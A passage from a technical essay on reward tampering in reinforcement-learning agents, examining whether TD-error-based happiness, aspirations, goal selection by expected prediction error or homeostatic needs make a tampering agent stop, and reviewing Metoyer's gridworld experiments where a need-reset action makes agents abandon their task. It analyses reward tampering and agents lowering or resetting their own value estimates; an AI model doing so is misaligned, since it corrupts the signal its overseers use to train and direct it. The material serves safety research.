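Later studies have supported the result. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed it. In 2026, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also reported the greater weight on prediction error in four further datasets, including one from a clinical sample. Its version of the formula also needed a term for gradual mood drift over the session that rewards and expectations did not explain.

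In this model, a guaranteed reward has a positive weight even though it produces no prediction error. Someone who received a guaranteed £1 on every trial would therefore settle at 0.52/(1 − 0.61) = 1.33 above baseline and stay there, whereas a measure based only on prediction error would return to zero.

This calculation probably relies on too literal a reading of the model. Players did not know what the next trial would offer, so even a guaranteed pound was partly a pleasant surprise when it appeared. If every trial offered the same pound, they might come to expect it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that expectations could adapt like this when circumstances change permanently, which would produce a hedonic treadmill. But their game never included a lasting change, so it can't show what happens when a reward is steady and fully predicted, as it is for an agent that has pressed its lever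 for a long time.

Activity in the ventral striatum, a region to which dopamine neurons project, correlated with later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that this activity mediated the effect of events on mood. They also cite a study in which L-DOPA, a drug that boosts dopamine, did not improve healthy volunteers' mood. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes later research which found that raising dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. On this evidence, a person who tampered with their own dopamine might react more strongly to events without being happier overall.

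Rutledge and colleagues distinguish momentary happiness from life satisfaction, and they asked about the two separately. They suggest that life satisfaction might still be related to momentary happiness added up over a long time. In TD learning, every update adds αδ to V, so in the one-state world V equals its starting level plus α times the sum of all prediction errors so far. If mood is δ, and life satisfaction is the sum of past moods, then life satisfaction rises and falls with V. An agent at the lever would have a neutral mood and permanently high life satisfaction. This is speculative as an account of people, but it would allow someone who lost a job to adapt completely in mood while their life satisfaction stayed low.

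Research on life events gives some support to distinguishing people's feelings from their judgements of their lives. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications, covering eight family and work events, and found that the events affected the two very differently. Evidence from a gambling game in which players report only how they feel at that moment therefore can't settle how a lasting change affects a person's satisfaction with life.

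### An agent's happiness as its TD error

Daswani and Leike wanted their definition of happiness as TD error to use only information that the agent has, and to agree with data on people. They equate reward with pleasure instead, and divide happiness into two parts:

- *Payout* is the reward the agent received minus the reward it expected.
- *Good news* is the change in its estimate of future rewards, compared with what it expected that estimate to be and discounted by γ.

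In one of their examples, a passenger on a budget flight unexpectedly gets a free drink, and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. If she had expected the plane to crash, the announcement would hardly change her expectations, and the drink would leave her slightly happy.

The lever example shows that the size of each part depends heavily on how the agent learns. Suppose an agent that plans ahead has worked honestly and expects a return of 10. When it first presses the lever, it immediately predicts that it can keep pressing forever. The payout is 10 − 1 = 9 and the good news is 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81, so its happiness is 90 on that step and zero afterwards. The tabular learner from the earlier example gets only the payout of 9 on its first press, and its error shrinks by 1% with each press after that. But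 those errors add up to 900, ten times the planner's total, because the learner moves only a tenth of the way towards each new estimate. Halving its step size would double the total again. Under this definition, a slow learner stays happy about the same lever for much longer because its estimate takes longer to reach the lever's true value.

Daswani and Leike also divide happiness into two sources, luck and pessimism. *Luck* is an outcome that is better than the true average, such as rolling a six with a fair die. *Pessimism* is expecting less than the true average, such as believing that a fair die is biased against you. An agent with perfect knowledge has an expected happiness of zero because it can't be pessimistic and its good and bad luck cancel on average. In a world without chance, its happiness is zero at every step.

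The theorem depends on what the agent knows rather than on how good its life is, so a fully informed agent that tampers with its reward is no happier than a fully informed agent that works honestly for a tenth as much reward.

Daswani and Leike use this to explain hedonic adaptation. After a big change, people learn to predict their rewards again, and their expected happiness returns to zero. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why different people have different baselines, and suggest that biology may be responsible, or that people learn to use the word "happy" for different levels of the same quantity. The theory also doesn't easily explain why most people's baseline is above neutral, since a positive average error would require people to keep underestimating their rewards for life. Rutledge's formula avoids this problem by including a constant, w₀, which *Language sentiment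 predicts changes in depressive symptoms* interprets as a person's baseline happiness. The formula doesn't explain where that baseline comes from.

To test the definition on people, Daswani and Leike obtained the smartphone data from Rutledge. They excluded 762 players whose ratings never varied after the first, which left 17,658. They assumed that players expected future trials to pay the average of their rewards so far, then added up the TD errors from each trial, giving recent trials more weight. Predicted and reported happiness had an average correlation of 0.56. Rutledge's formula reached 0.60, and a model that used only the rewards reached 0.59.

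They rightly call the result inconclusive. Trials were worth only 5.5 points on average, while a single trial could gain or lose up to 220. When the expected reward is close to zero, subtracting it makes little difference, so the TD error and the reward are nearly the same number. Allowing for people's stronger reaction to losses raised the fit of their model to 0.60, but that doesn't separate the two explanations either. Their definition was also at a disadvantage against Rutledge's formula, which had three weights fitted to human ratings, while theirs had none.

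A better test would keep expected rewards well away from zero. Experimenters could add 100 points to every outcome for one group of players and tell them so, leaving the differences between options unchanged. If happiness is the TD error, the extra points should raise happiness ratings at first but have no effect once the players expect them. If happiness depends on recent rewards, the ratings should stay higher. The game would have to last much longer than 30 trials for expectations to settle.

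### What each definition implies for a tamperer

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) instead defines happiness as a subjective reward. This is a weighted sum of the ordinary reward r, the amount by which r exceeds the agent's estimate Q for that action, and the amount by which r exceeds an aspiration level set by the designer. The agent's Q-learning update uses this sum in place of r, so happiness directly affects behaviour.

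The effect of expectations can be seen first by leaving out the aspiration and giving r a weight of 1 and the comparison with Q a weight of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose estimate for the lever starts at zero gets a subjective reward of 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 from its first press. As its estimate rises towards 55, the subjective reward falls to 5.5. An agent that has only ever worked honestly settles at 0.55. So the tamperer adapts, losing half of its initial satisfaction, but remains ten times as satisfied as the honest agent.

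Aspirations can leave the agent permanently dissatisfied. If r and the comparison with an aspiration of 30 each have a weight of one half, the lever gives a subjective reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 30) = −5, while honest work gives −14. Once the agent has learned both values, it still presses the lever, because work would leave it more dissatisfied. The gap of 9 between the two is the same as it would be without an aspiration.

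Dissatisfaction does change the agent's behavior before then. Because every reward is below zero, the agent's estimate for the lever becomes negative, and any untried action with a starting estimate of zero looks better. The agent will therefore try the alternatives and find a lever that gives 40 sooner, if one exists. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, agents with expectations and comparisons in their reward were less happy than ordinary agents but learned faster, partly because comparisons encouraged them to explore. Aspirations that were too high made them perform worse, and agents choosing among very similar options stayed dissatisfied without performing any better. Dissatisfaction can therefore lead to escalation, but only because the designer put it into the reward.

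The next table applies four definitions to the original lever, which gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for honest work. The third column describes an agent that has pressed the lever for a long time, and the last column shows a single step of honest work after that. In the aspiration row, the reward and its comparison with an aspiration of 20 each have a weight of one half.

| Satisfaction is | First press | After long pressing | One honest step |
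|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Value estimate after the step | 10.9 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Prediction error | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Reward compared with an aspiration | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The tamperer ends up satisfied if we measure satisfaction by reward or value, and neutral if we measure it by prediction error. If we measure it by comparison with this particular aspiration, the tamperer is neutral from the start. It keeps pressing in all four cases. To predict that it stops, we would have to add a rule connecting its satisfaction to its choices, such as leaving whenever its prediction error reaches zero, and ordinary TD methods contain no such rule. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents whose goal is positive prediction error, and the prediction for those agents would be different.

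The human evidence doesn't supply the missing rule either. People whose happiness has returned to its earlier level after a lottery win or a wedding don't necessarily want to give up the money or the marriage. A quantity that explains how someone feels from moment to moment can also leave out something that affects their choices. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a learning task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Reward size affected what people chose, but their happiness depended on errors in predicting the probability, not on how large the reward turned out to be.

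A TD error of zero is a fact about an agent's predictions. It would show that an agent that tampers with its reward had stopped enjoying it only if the agent could have experiences and its enjoyment depended on prediction error, as human mood partly seems to.

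## Agents that seek to do better than they expect

If a designer made prediction error the agent's goal, the agent would follow something like the rule that the boredom argument needs. A steady seized reward would stop serving that goal once the agent had learned to expect it. The agent's next step would depend on whether it could change the reward, its goal or its own expectations.

### How fast the reward has to grow

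In the one-state world, the prediction error is r − (1 − γ)V, and each update adds αδ to V. If the agent holds δ at a constant d, V rises by αd per step. To stay ahead of V, the reward has to rise on every step by

α(1 − γ)d

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and d = 9, the reward rises by 0.09 per step. A reward that starts at 10 reaches 100 after 1,000 steps and 1,000 after 11,000, while the prediction error stays at 9 throughout. This is a hedonic treadmill, because the reward must keep rising to exceed the agent's expectations by the same amount. The growth is steady rather than explosive, and it is slower for an agent that learns more slowly or gives more weight to the distant future. At γ = 0.99, the reward needs to rise by only 0.009 per step. If γ is 0.9 but the step size shrinks as 1/t, getting from 10 to 100 takes about 10⁴³ steps, because the agent soon almost stops adjusting its expectations.

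The formula assumes that the agent has a single estimate, which trails behind the reward. An agent that understood its own escalation would include the coming increases in its estimate. If its reward were 10 and grew by 0.09 per step, it would estimate the value at 108.1 instead of 100, and its prediction error would be zero. Prediction errors can even be negative while rewards rise. In an example from Daswani and Leike, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives more pleasure with each dose but harms her in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo, so feeling pleasure is bad news because it suggests she is getting the drug. A well-informed agent that wanted positive errors would have to exceed its own forecasts, which is hard to do on purpose.

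A cap on the reward limits the total error the agent can accumulate. With the reward capped at 10, the errors still add up to 900 as V rises from 10 to 100. Taking breaks from tampering doesn't help, because letting V fall back to 10 through honest work produces errors that add up to −900, which cancel the 900 from the next rise.

The order of rewards does matter over a limited period. Starting from V = 10, a hundred steps of honest work followed by a hundred lever presses produce errors that total 571, compared with 209 in the reverse order. An agent that maximized the undiscounted sum of its errors would therefore leave the presses until last. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments even when they earned less overall, and interprets this as a preference for positive prediction error. With discounting at γ = 0.9, however, the agent would press first, because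 errors a hundred steps away would have almost no weight.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman's proposal is about agents that choose their own goals. The agent picks a state as its goal, then receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 otherwise. If it picked goals by their value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach. Gershman instead has it pick the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of the errors it can expect:

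U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Writing V̂ for the agent's estimate, to distinguish it from the true value V, the first two terms are

[r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)]

The two terms in V̂(s₁) cancel, and so does every later estimate. What remains is the discounted sum of rewards minus the starting estimate, so on average

U = V − V̂

For the original lever, an agent that has only worked honestly has V̂ = 10, while pressing forever is worth V = 100, so U is 90. Once the agent has learned the lever's value, U is zero. Gershman calls this quenching and gives the example of a maze, where an agent that maximises value would stay at the rewarding end point if it could, but one that seeks expected prediction error has no reason to stay.

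The cancellation requires the agent's estimates to stay bounded, and to stay frozen (or change only slowly) while it adds up the errors. With frozen estimates, the discounted errors from the lever total 90. If the agent keeps learning, they total 82.6 with α = 0.1 and 47.4 with α = 1. Freezing the estimates leaves out part of the adaptation that the theory is meant to capture.

Quenching doesn't by itself make the agent leave the lever. For a fixed goal, V̂(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Gershman likewise notes that maximising U is equivalent to maximising value up to a constant. With V̂ at 100, the agent keeps pressing because pressing forever has a U of 0, while a single honest step has −9 and leaving for good has −90.

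The agent leaves the lever only if it can adopt another goal that has its own value estimate. A goal worth 5 that the agent currently values at 0 has a U of 5, so the agent prefers it to a mastered lever worth 100, which has a U of 0. The boredom argument therefore holds for agents that use expected prediction error to choose their goals, but not for agents that use it only to choose actions.

It is less clear how an agent could know that a goal worth 5 is worth more than its own estimate, because knowing this should already have led it to raise the estimate. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect outcomes to exceed its estimates on average, so an agent that seeks to beat its estimates needs a second predictor to anticipate the first one's errors. Gershman says goal selection has to anticipate positive errors, and names Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias algorithm as the closest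 existing method. That algorithm keeps a separate estimate of the expected TD error for each action. Gershman also says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, so there are no experiments on whether such agents abandon a seized reward.

A more general version of the proposal mixes value and error. With w for the weight on value, the agent maximises

wV + (1 − w)U = V − (1 − w)V̂

This is ordinary value at w = 1 and expected prediction error at w = 0. A mastered goal counts for wV. The table compares a mastered lever worth 100 with another goal worth 30, before and after the agent masters the other goal.

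| Weight on value, w | Mastered lever | New goal, estimate still 0 | New goal once mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

An agent with a weight on value of w = 0.2 leaves the lever for the new goal, masters it and then returns to the lever. This fits Gershman's description of agents with a small weight on value, which seek prediction errors until few are left and then maximise value. If the supply of goals is finite, an agent with any positive weight eventually returns to the lever. The agent is indifferent after mastering everything only if w = 0.

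Forgetting can also bring it back. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that learns tasks such as pushing a cube and picking it up, and focuses on the tasks where its competence is changing fastest. When the agent forgot a task it had mastered, its measured learning progress on that task rose and it returned to the task. This is useful for relearning skills, but an agent that forgot half of the lever's value, so that V̂ fell to 50, would have a U of 50 even though the lever hadn't changed.

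### Lowering expectations instead of raising the reward

Gershman argues that self-deception is a poor strategy for an agent of this kind because making everything rewarding would drive its expected prediction error to zero, and inflating its errors, for instance by learning more slowly, would lose it value.

The argument about making everything rewarding is right in the long run if rewards have a ceiling, as they do in Gershman's model. But the prediction error takes time to reach zero. If an agent used to a reward of 1 changes every reward to 10, the true value of its situation rises to 100 while its estimate is still 10. Its expected prediction error rises to 90 before it starts to fall. An agent that considered only this initial rise would make the change, and would eventually be in a world where nothing could exceed its expectations.

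The argument about slow learning is weaker for an agent that is already tampering. Slow learning reduces the value an agent obtains when it still has something useful to learn, but an agent at the best available lever only has to keep pressing it. Its reward is 10 however fast it learns, but after 230 presses its prediction error is 0.9 if α is 0.1, about 7.2 if α is 0.01, and still 9 if it has stopped learning.

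An agent can also raise U = V − V̂ more directly, by lowering its estimate V̂ without changing anything in the world. Daswani and Leike observe that if an agent fixes its estimate below r_min/(1 − γ) everywhere, where r_min is the smallest possible reward, its prediction error is positive at every step. If the smallest reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 10. With the estimate fixed at 0, honest work produces an error of 1 at every step. With the estimate fixed at −1,000, it produces an error of 101, far more than an agent with accurate expectations ever got from the lever. Capping the reward does not limit this error, because the agent can raise it by lowering the estimate further.

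Daswani and Leike add that the agent wouldn't act sensibly, and that an agent maximising its own happiness is "no longer a reinforcement learner". The number it stores no longer estimates anything. Ordinary updates would pull that number back up, so the agent has to either switch off its learning or keep reversing the updates.

Resetting the value estimate V from time to time works almost as well. Suppose the agent can reset V to 10, which takes one step and produces no prediction error. Its best schedule is to press the lever 14 times and then reset, which gives an average error of about 7.9 per step indefinitely, with a reward that never exceeds 10. Without resets, the agent would have to raise its reward without limit to sustain that average. An agent that can edit its own expectations therefore has much less reason to keep raising its reward, but it continues to tamper with both the reward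 and the estimate.

Whether the resets damage the agent's behaviour depends on whether it also uses the estimates to choose actions. A Q-learning agent does, so if it resets its entry for the lever to 10 while its entry for work is still 91, it will go back to work. An actor-critic agent has a separate policy, so the habit of pressing survives. But if the critic's estimate is very low, everything the agent tries is better than expected. At V = −1,000, a press produces an error of 110 and an honest step 101, so the actor strongly reinforces whichever the agent happens to do, and chance has much more influence on which habit forms.

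Low expectations can also backfire if they extend to options the agent hasn't tried. In Daswani and Leike's two-state example, where the agent has to accept a reward of −1 to reach a steady reward of 2, the slightly pessimistic agent never moves, so its prediction error is always zero. The slightly optimistic agent gets an error of about −1 and then, with α = 0.1, positive errors that add up to about 40 as it learns. An agent therefore benefits from self-deception only if it expects little from what it is doing but enough from the alternatives to try them.

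### Seeking surprises of either sign

Several implemented agents seek large TD errors of either sign, because their designers want them to explore and such errors mark places where the value estimates are wrong. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) says that taking the absolute value of the error is necessary where rewards are rare, because it lets the agent use the errors that a neural network makes in unfamiliar states.

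The most detailed account of what goes wrong is by Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*. They train two policies at once. One learns the task from the ordinary reward, while the other seeks out states where the first one's TD error is large. They found three causes of instability and a remedy for each:

- The two policies can behave so differently that the task policy learns badly from the data. The agent therefore mixes them, at each step favouring the suggested action that promises the larger gain.
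- The absolute error is never negative, so an agent that adds it up has a reason to avoid finishing the task. The error-seeking policy instead looks for the single largest error on its path.
- The errors change as the task policy learns, so the error-seeker's goal keeps moving. Its value network therefore receives a summary of the task policy's current estimates, taken at 16 sample points.

They tested the method on eight simulated control problems, each in three versions, with frequent rewards, rare rewards, or rare rewards plus a penalty for every action. Adding it to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, made little difference with frequent rewards and helped most when actions were penalized. On a pendulum swing-up task with penalized actions, no run of the standard algorithm reached the goal. Of the remedies, mixing the policies helped most, while looking for the largest error made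 results on the pendulum task worse.

The moving goal may make the learning process break down, which is one kind of instability, and this can happen without any tampering. Once an agent has learned the average reward of each lever, a lever that always gives 10 yields no error, while one that gives 0 or 18 at random still yields an absolute error of 9 every time. An agent that sought absolute error and could tamper with its reward would therefore make the reward unpredictable instead of keeping it high. Griesbach and D'Eramo warn that their error-seeking policy could get stuck on random rewards in this way. With signed errors, the surprises of +9 and −9 cancel. Gershman prefers signed errors because an agent that seeks both good and bad surprises may spend a lot of time in bad states.

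Rewards for surprising observations have a similar weakness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display of random digits and colours, or leave the display on. The agent already knows the odds behind the display, so watching it teaches nothing. Yet under two standard measures of surprise, the best policy at every discount factor is to skip the inspection and watch the display. These rewards are based on predicting observations, not on TD errors. They also have no cap, which *Satisfied, Not Solving* notes is true of prediction-error rewards in general.

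One remedy is to reward the agent for how much it learns. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compared ten reward schemes on a task with noisy distractions and found that simple rewards for the amount of learning worked well, provided the learners could tell when they had finished learning. Such a learner would lower its step size at the random lever once only noise was left, and the lever would stop producing reward.

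### Expectations and aspirations as part of the reward

Dubey and colleagues include surprise in the reward itself, which is a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and its comparisons with expectation and aspiration. They searched for the weights and aspiration level that maximized ordinary reward in each environment, so their results show how well agents can perform with these terms when the terms are well tuned.

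Three of the tests used a 7 × 7 gridworld. Food gave a reward of 1, poison −1, and a few squares were hard to leave. The table shows the average total ordinary reward for the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Ordinary reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
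| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Agent moved to a random square after eating (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |

Aspirations speed up learning by penalizing empty squares. With an aspiration of 0.95, the agent gets −0.95 for each one, so squares it has visited soon look worse than squares it hasn't. Expectations help mostly when the food moves. In a smaller four-state example with γ = 0.99, the value of the food state settled at 100 for the ordinary agent and at only 1.04 for the agent with both expectations and aspirations. When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent stayed in the empty spot for a long time, while the other agent's low estimate soon dropped and it left.

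The drawback is a lower felt reward, the weighted sum that the agent learns from. In one test, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs drifted constantly. The agent that did best raised its aspiration by 0.005 on every step. It earned 34,609 on average, against 32,220 for the ordinary agent, but its felt reward kept falling.

An aspiration that is too high can also worsen the behaviour it is meant to improve. In a 13 × 13 grid where eating sent the agent somewhere else, an agent with only an aspiration came to avoid the food. In a simplified version, eating always sent it back to the starting area. The values of those squares had become very negative because the agent had passed through them so often, falling short of its aspiration each time. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Adding expectations fixed this, since expecting something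 bad and getting nothing then counts as a gain. A designer can also set up the low-expectations exploit by making the aspiration too low. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square counts as a reward of 0.1, and Dubey and colleagues expect that the agent would most likely never find the food.

The original lever shows what the expectation term does to a tamperer. Suppose the felt reward is just r − Q, where Q is the agent's estimate for the action it took. For an agent that keeps pressing, the prediction error is

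δ = (r − Q) + γQ − Q = r − (2 − γ)Q

The temporal-difference error reaches zero at Q = r/(2 − γ). With r = 10 and γ = 0.9, Q settles at 9.09. The first press, with Q at zero, gave a felt reward of 10. Once the agent has adapted, a press gives 10 − 9.09 = 0.91, a drop of more than nine tenths.

The agent still prefers the lever. Its estimate for one step of honest work, followed by a return to pressing, settles at (1 + 0.9 × 9.09)/2 = 4.59, about half the estimate for the lever. Reward minus expectation would also be much lower for an honest step, at 1 − 4.59 = −3.59, than for another press. Changing the weight on the expectation term can't reverse this preference, because the action with the higher ordinary reward always has the higher settled estimate.

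A new lever can briefly draw this agent away from a better one. Suppose the new lever gives only 5 and its estimated value starts at 0. The first press feels like 5, and the agent adds the discounted value of going back to the old lever, so the target for the update is 5 + 0.9 × 9.09 = 13.2. If α is 0.9, as in some of Dubey and colleagues' simulations, the new lever's estimate jumps to 11.9 and the agent switches to it. A second press lowers the estimate to 4.6, and the agent returns to the old lever, which gives 10. If α is 0.1, the first press raises the new lever's estimate only to 1.3, and the agent doesn't switch.

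The expectation term matters more if the old lever breaks. Each unrewarded press then lowers the agent's estimate for the lever by 11%, compared with 1% for an ordinary agent. After six presses the estimate is below the one for honest work. Judging rewards by its expectations therefore makes an agent abandon failed tampering sooner, in addition to greatly reducing what it gets from successful tampering.

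## Rewards that can be fully satisfied

A thirsty animal eventually stops drinking, however accurately it predicted the water. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) models this by defining reward as the reduction of an internal need, so the reward runs out when the need is met. An agent that tampers by satisfying its needs directly therefore has little to gain from doing so repeatedly, but experiments show that it may still fail to learn its task.

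### Needs, set points and drive

Each need has a current level h and a set point h*, the ideal level. The drive D measures how far the agent is from all its set points taken together:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the needs, and the exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an agent needs only water, is 4 units short, and gets 1 unit from each drink. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall. The first four drinks reduce it from 16 to 9, 4, 1 and 0, giving rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A fifth drink would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about food, which rewards a hungry animal but punishes one that is already full.

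Other needs also affect the reward. If the agent is 4 units short of food as well, its first drink gives a reward of about 4.3 instead of 7. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour.

### Having enough and expecting it

An older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated most clearly illustrates that satiety differs from prediction. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water. Animals that drank this water pecked the yellow key more and more often, then less and less. Animals that received the water directly into the stomach never learned to peck it.

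In the simulation, the agents that drank water pecked the yellow key more as they learned what it did, and less as they approached their set point. They slowed down because they were less thirsty, not because they had learned to predict the water well by then. If they became thirsty again, they would start pecking at once, without relearning anything.

Keramati and Gutkin also predict what happens if each dose suddenly shrinks from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. Their simulated agent waits for the usual interval, presses the lever, and gets much less than it expected. It then presses several more times in quick succession to make up the difference, and settles at a higher rate than before. It presses more because it still has a shortfall to fill, whereas an ordinary TD agent would value the weakened lever less. Counting only the presses might suggest escalation, but the agent's total intake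 stays roughly the same.

### Why the total reward has a cap

The four drinks paid 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16, which is exactly the starting drive. This is true in general, because the intermediate drives cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_last − D_end) = D₀ − D_end

Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed D₀. Discounting lowers it further. For an agent that never stops, the discounted return is

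D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that maximising this return is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives. The best policy is to get close to the set point quickly and stay there. Without discounting, the term in brackets disappears, and an agent could drift far from its set point without reducing its return, as long as it eventually came back.

The cap still holds when needs grow back, because the agent loses reward as they grow. If its water shortfall grows from 0 to 3 units, it loses 9 in reward, and drinking can at most restore that 9. If a designer rewarded relief without penalizing growth, there would be no cap, and the agent could gain reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking.

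The earlier lever, which gave a reward of 10 on every step, was worth 100 at γ = 0.9 and would be worth 1,000 at γ = 0.99. But the cap on a homeostatic reward stays at D₀ whatever the value of γ. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded objectives of this kind lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. It introduces gridworld tests in which an agent loses points for having too much food as well as too little.

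A simulation by Keramati and Gutkin gives this idea some support. An agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. However, the agent had no task and nothing to tamper with.

The cap also holds only if the reward tracks the real need. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste how much a food or drink will help, and bases the reward on that estimate. They suggest that saccharin is attractive because its taste leads animals to overestimate its benefit. In the water example, a drink that seemed to supply 1 unit but supplied none would give a reward of 7 every time, because the shortfall would stay at 4. Unless the agent corrected its estimate, the total reward would grow without limit.

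A bonus that doesn't depend on satiety has a similar effect. To model very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant to the reward for each portion. With a bonus of 4 per drink, the fifth and sixth drinks would still give rewards of 3 and 1, so the agent would stop 2 units past its set point. It would also collect the bonus again whenever the need returned, so its total reward could grow without limit.

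The set point can also move. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models each dose of cocaine as satisfying a need and slightly raising its set point, so intake can escalate until the set point reaches an upper limit. However, *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration* disputes that tolerance causes the escalation.

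### An agent that can reset its needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether the cap protects a task, using two small grid games. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success gives a reward close to 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it barely makes the time limit.

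The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick up a key and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little on every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up a key or opening the door lowers the matching need by up to 1. The agent observes its needs, and its reward is the task reward plus the fall in drive.

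In half of the DoorKey comparison, one action that normally does nothing instead reset all three needs to zero. This is reward tampering through the inputs, since the action changes the needs fed into the reward function but not the function itself. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, in 20 runs per setting. Some settings used advantage normalisation, which rescales the signal that trains the actor. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training.

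| DoorKey setting | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Presses per step with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs grow by 1/160 per step, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 |
| Needs grow by 1/160 per step, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.096 |
| Needs grow by 1/40 per step, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.270 |
| Needs grow by 1/40 per step, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.189 |

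In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. They solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

Agents that could use the reset to satisfy their own needs did worse than agents with no needs. With normalisation, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

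### The reward favours solving the task

The agents gave up the task even though solving it would have yielded more reward than pressing alone. An agent that never solves the task can collect at most 0.75 per episode, whatever it does about its needs. Metoyer compared this limit with routes that solve the task on 200 random layouts of each game. Even on the least favourable layout, pressing once or twice and then solving the task returned about 1.46 after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents collected about 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts, less than half as much.

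Metoyer also computed the best policy exactly on a smaller grid, leaving out the need for new views. With slow growth, the best policy presses once at the start and then solves the task. With fast growth, it presses twice. Pressing adds only 0.012 or 0.048 to the return compared with never pressing, probably because an agent that solves the task satisfies the needs for a key and an open door along the way.

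Metoyer compared the routes after the experiments, and only for the sampled layouts. The comparison also treats the whole grid as visible, whereas the PPO agents saw a 7 × 7 patch. That limited view is unlikely to explain why the agents failed to learn a policy that their reward favoured. Agents with the same view solved the task in most runs without the reset, and they could have used much the same policy when the reset was available.

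### How the agents failed

These agents' choices stayed close to random, so they had not settled on the reset button. Median entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, where seven equally likely actions would give 1.95. The agents usually picked up the key (73–92% of episodes) but seldom got the door open (14–17%), and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

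The agents pressed less often than a random agent, which would press on one step in seven, when the needs grew back slowly, and more often when they grew back quickly. In the normalised runs, they pressed about every 16 steps with slow growth and about every 4 with fast growth. In both cases, a need left alone would have grown to about 0.1 in the average gap between presses. Without normalisation, the corresponding figures differed more, at about 0.07 and 0.13.

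Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that nearly random behaviour already collects most of the available satisfaction. A random agent in a full-length DoorKey episode would press about 91 times, enough to keep its needs low without any skill. Pressing brings an immediate reward, while the goal reward arrives rarely, so the agent mostly learns when to press.

The training logs fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically first after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned the task and then declined. Most seem to have reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

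Metoyer used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, including a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The failed policies were almost as random as possible, so the failure may depend on this bonus, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### A price on each press

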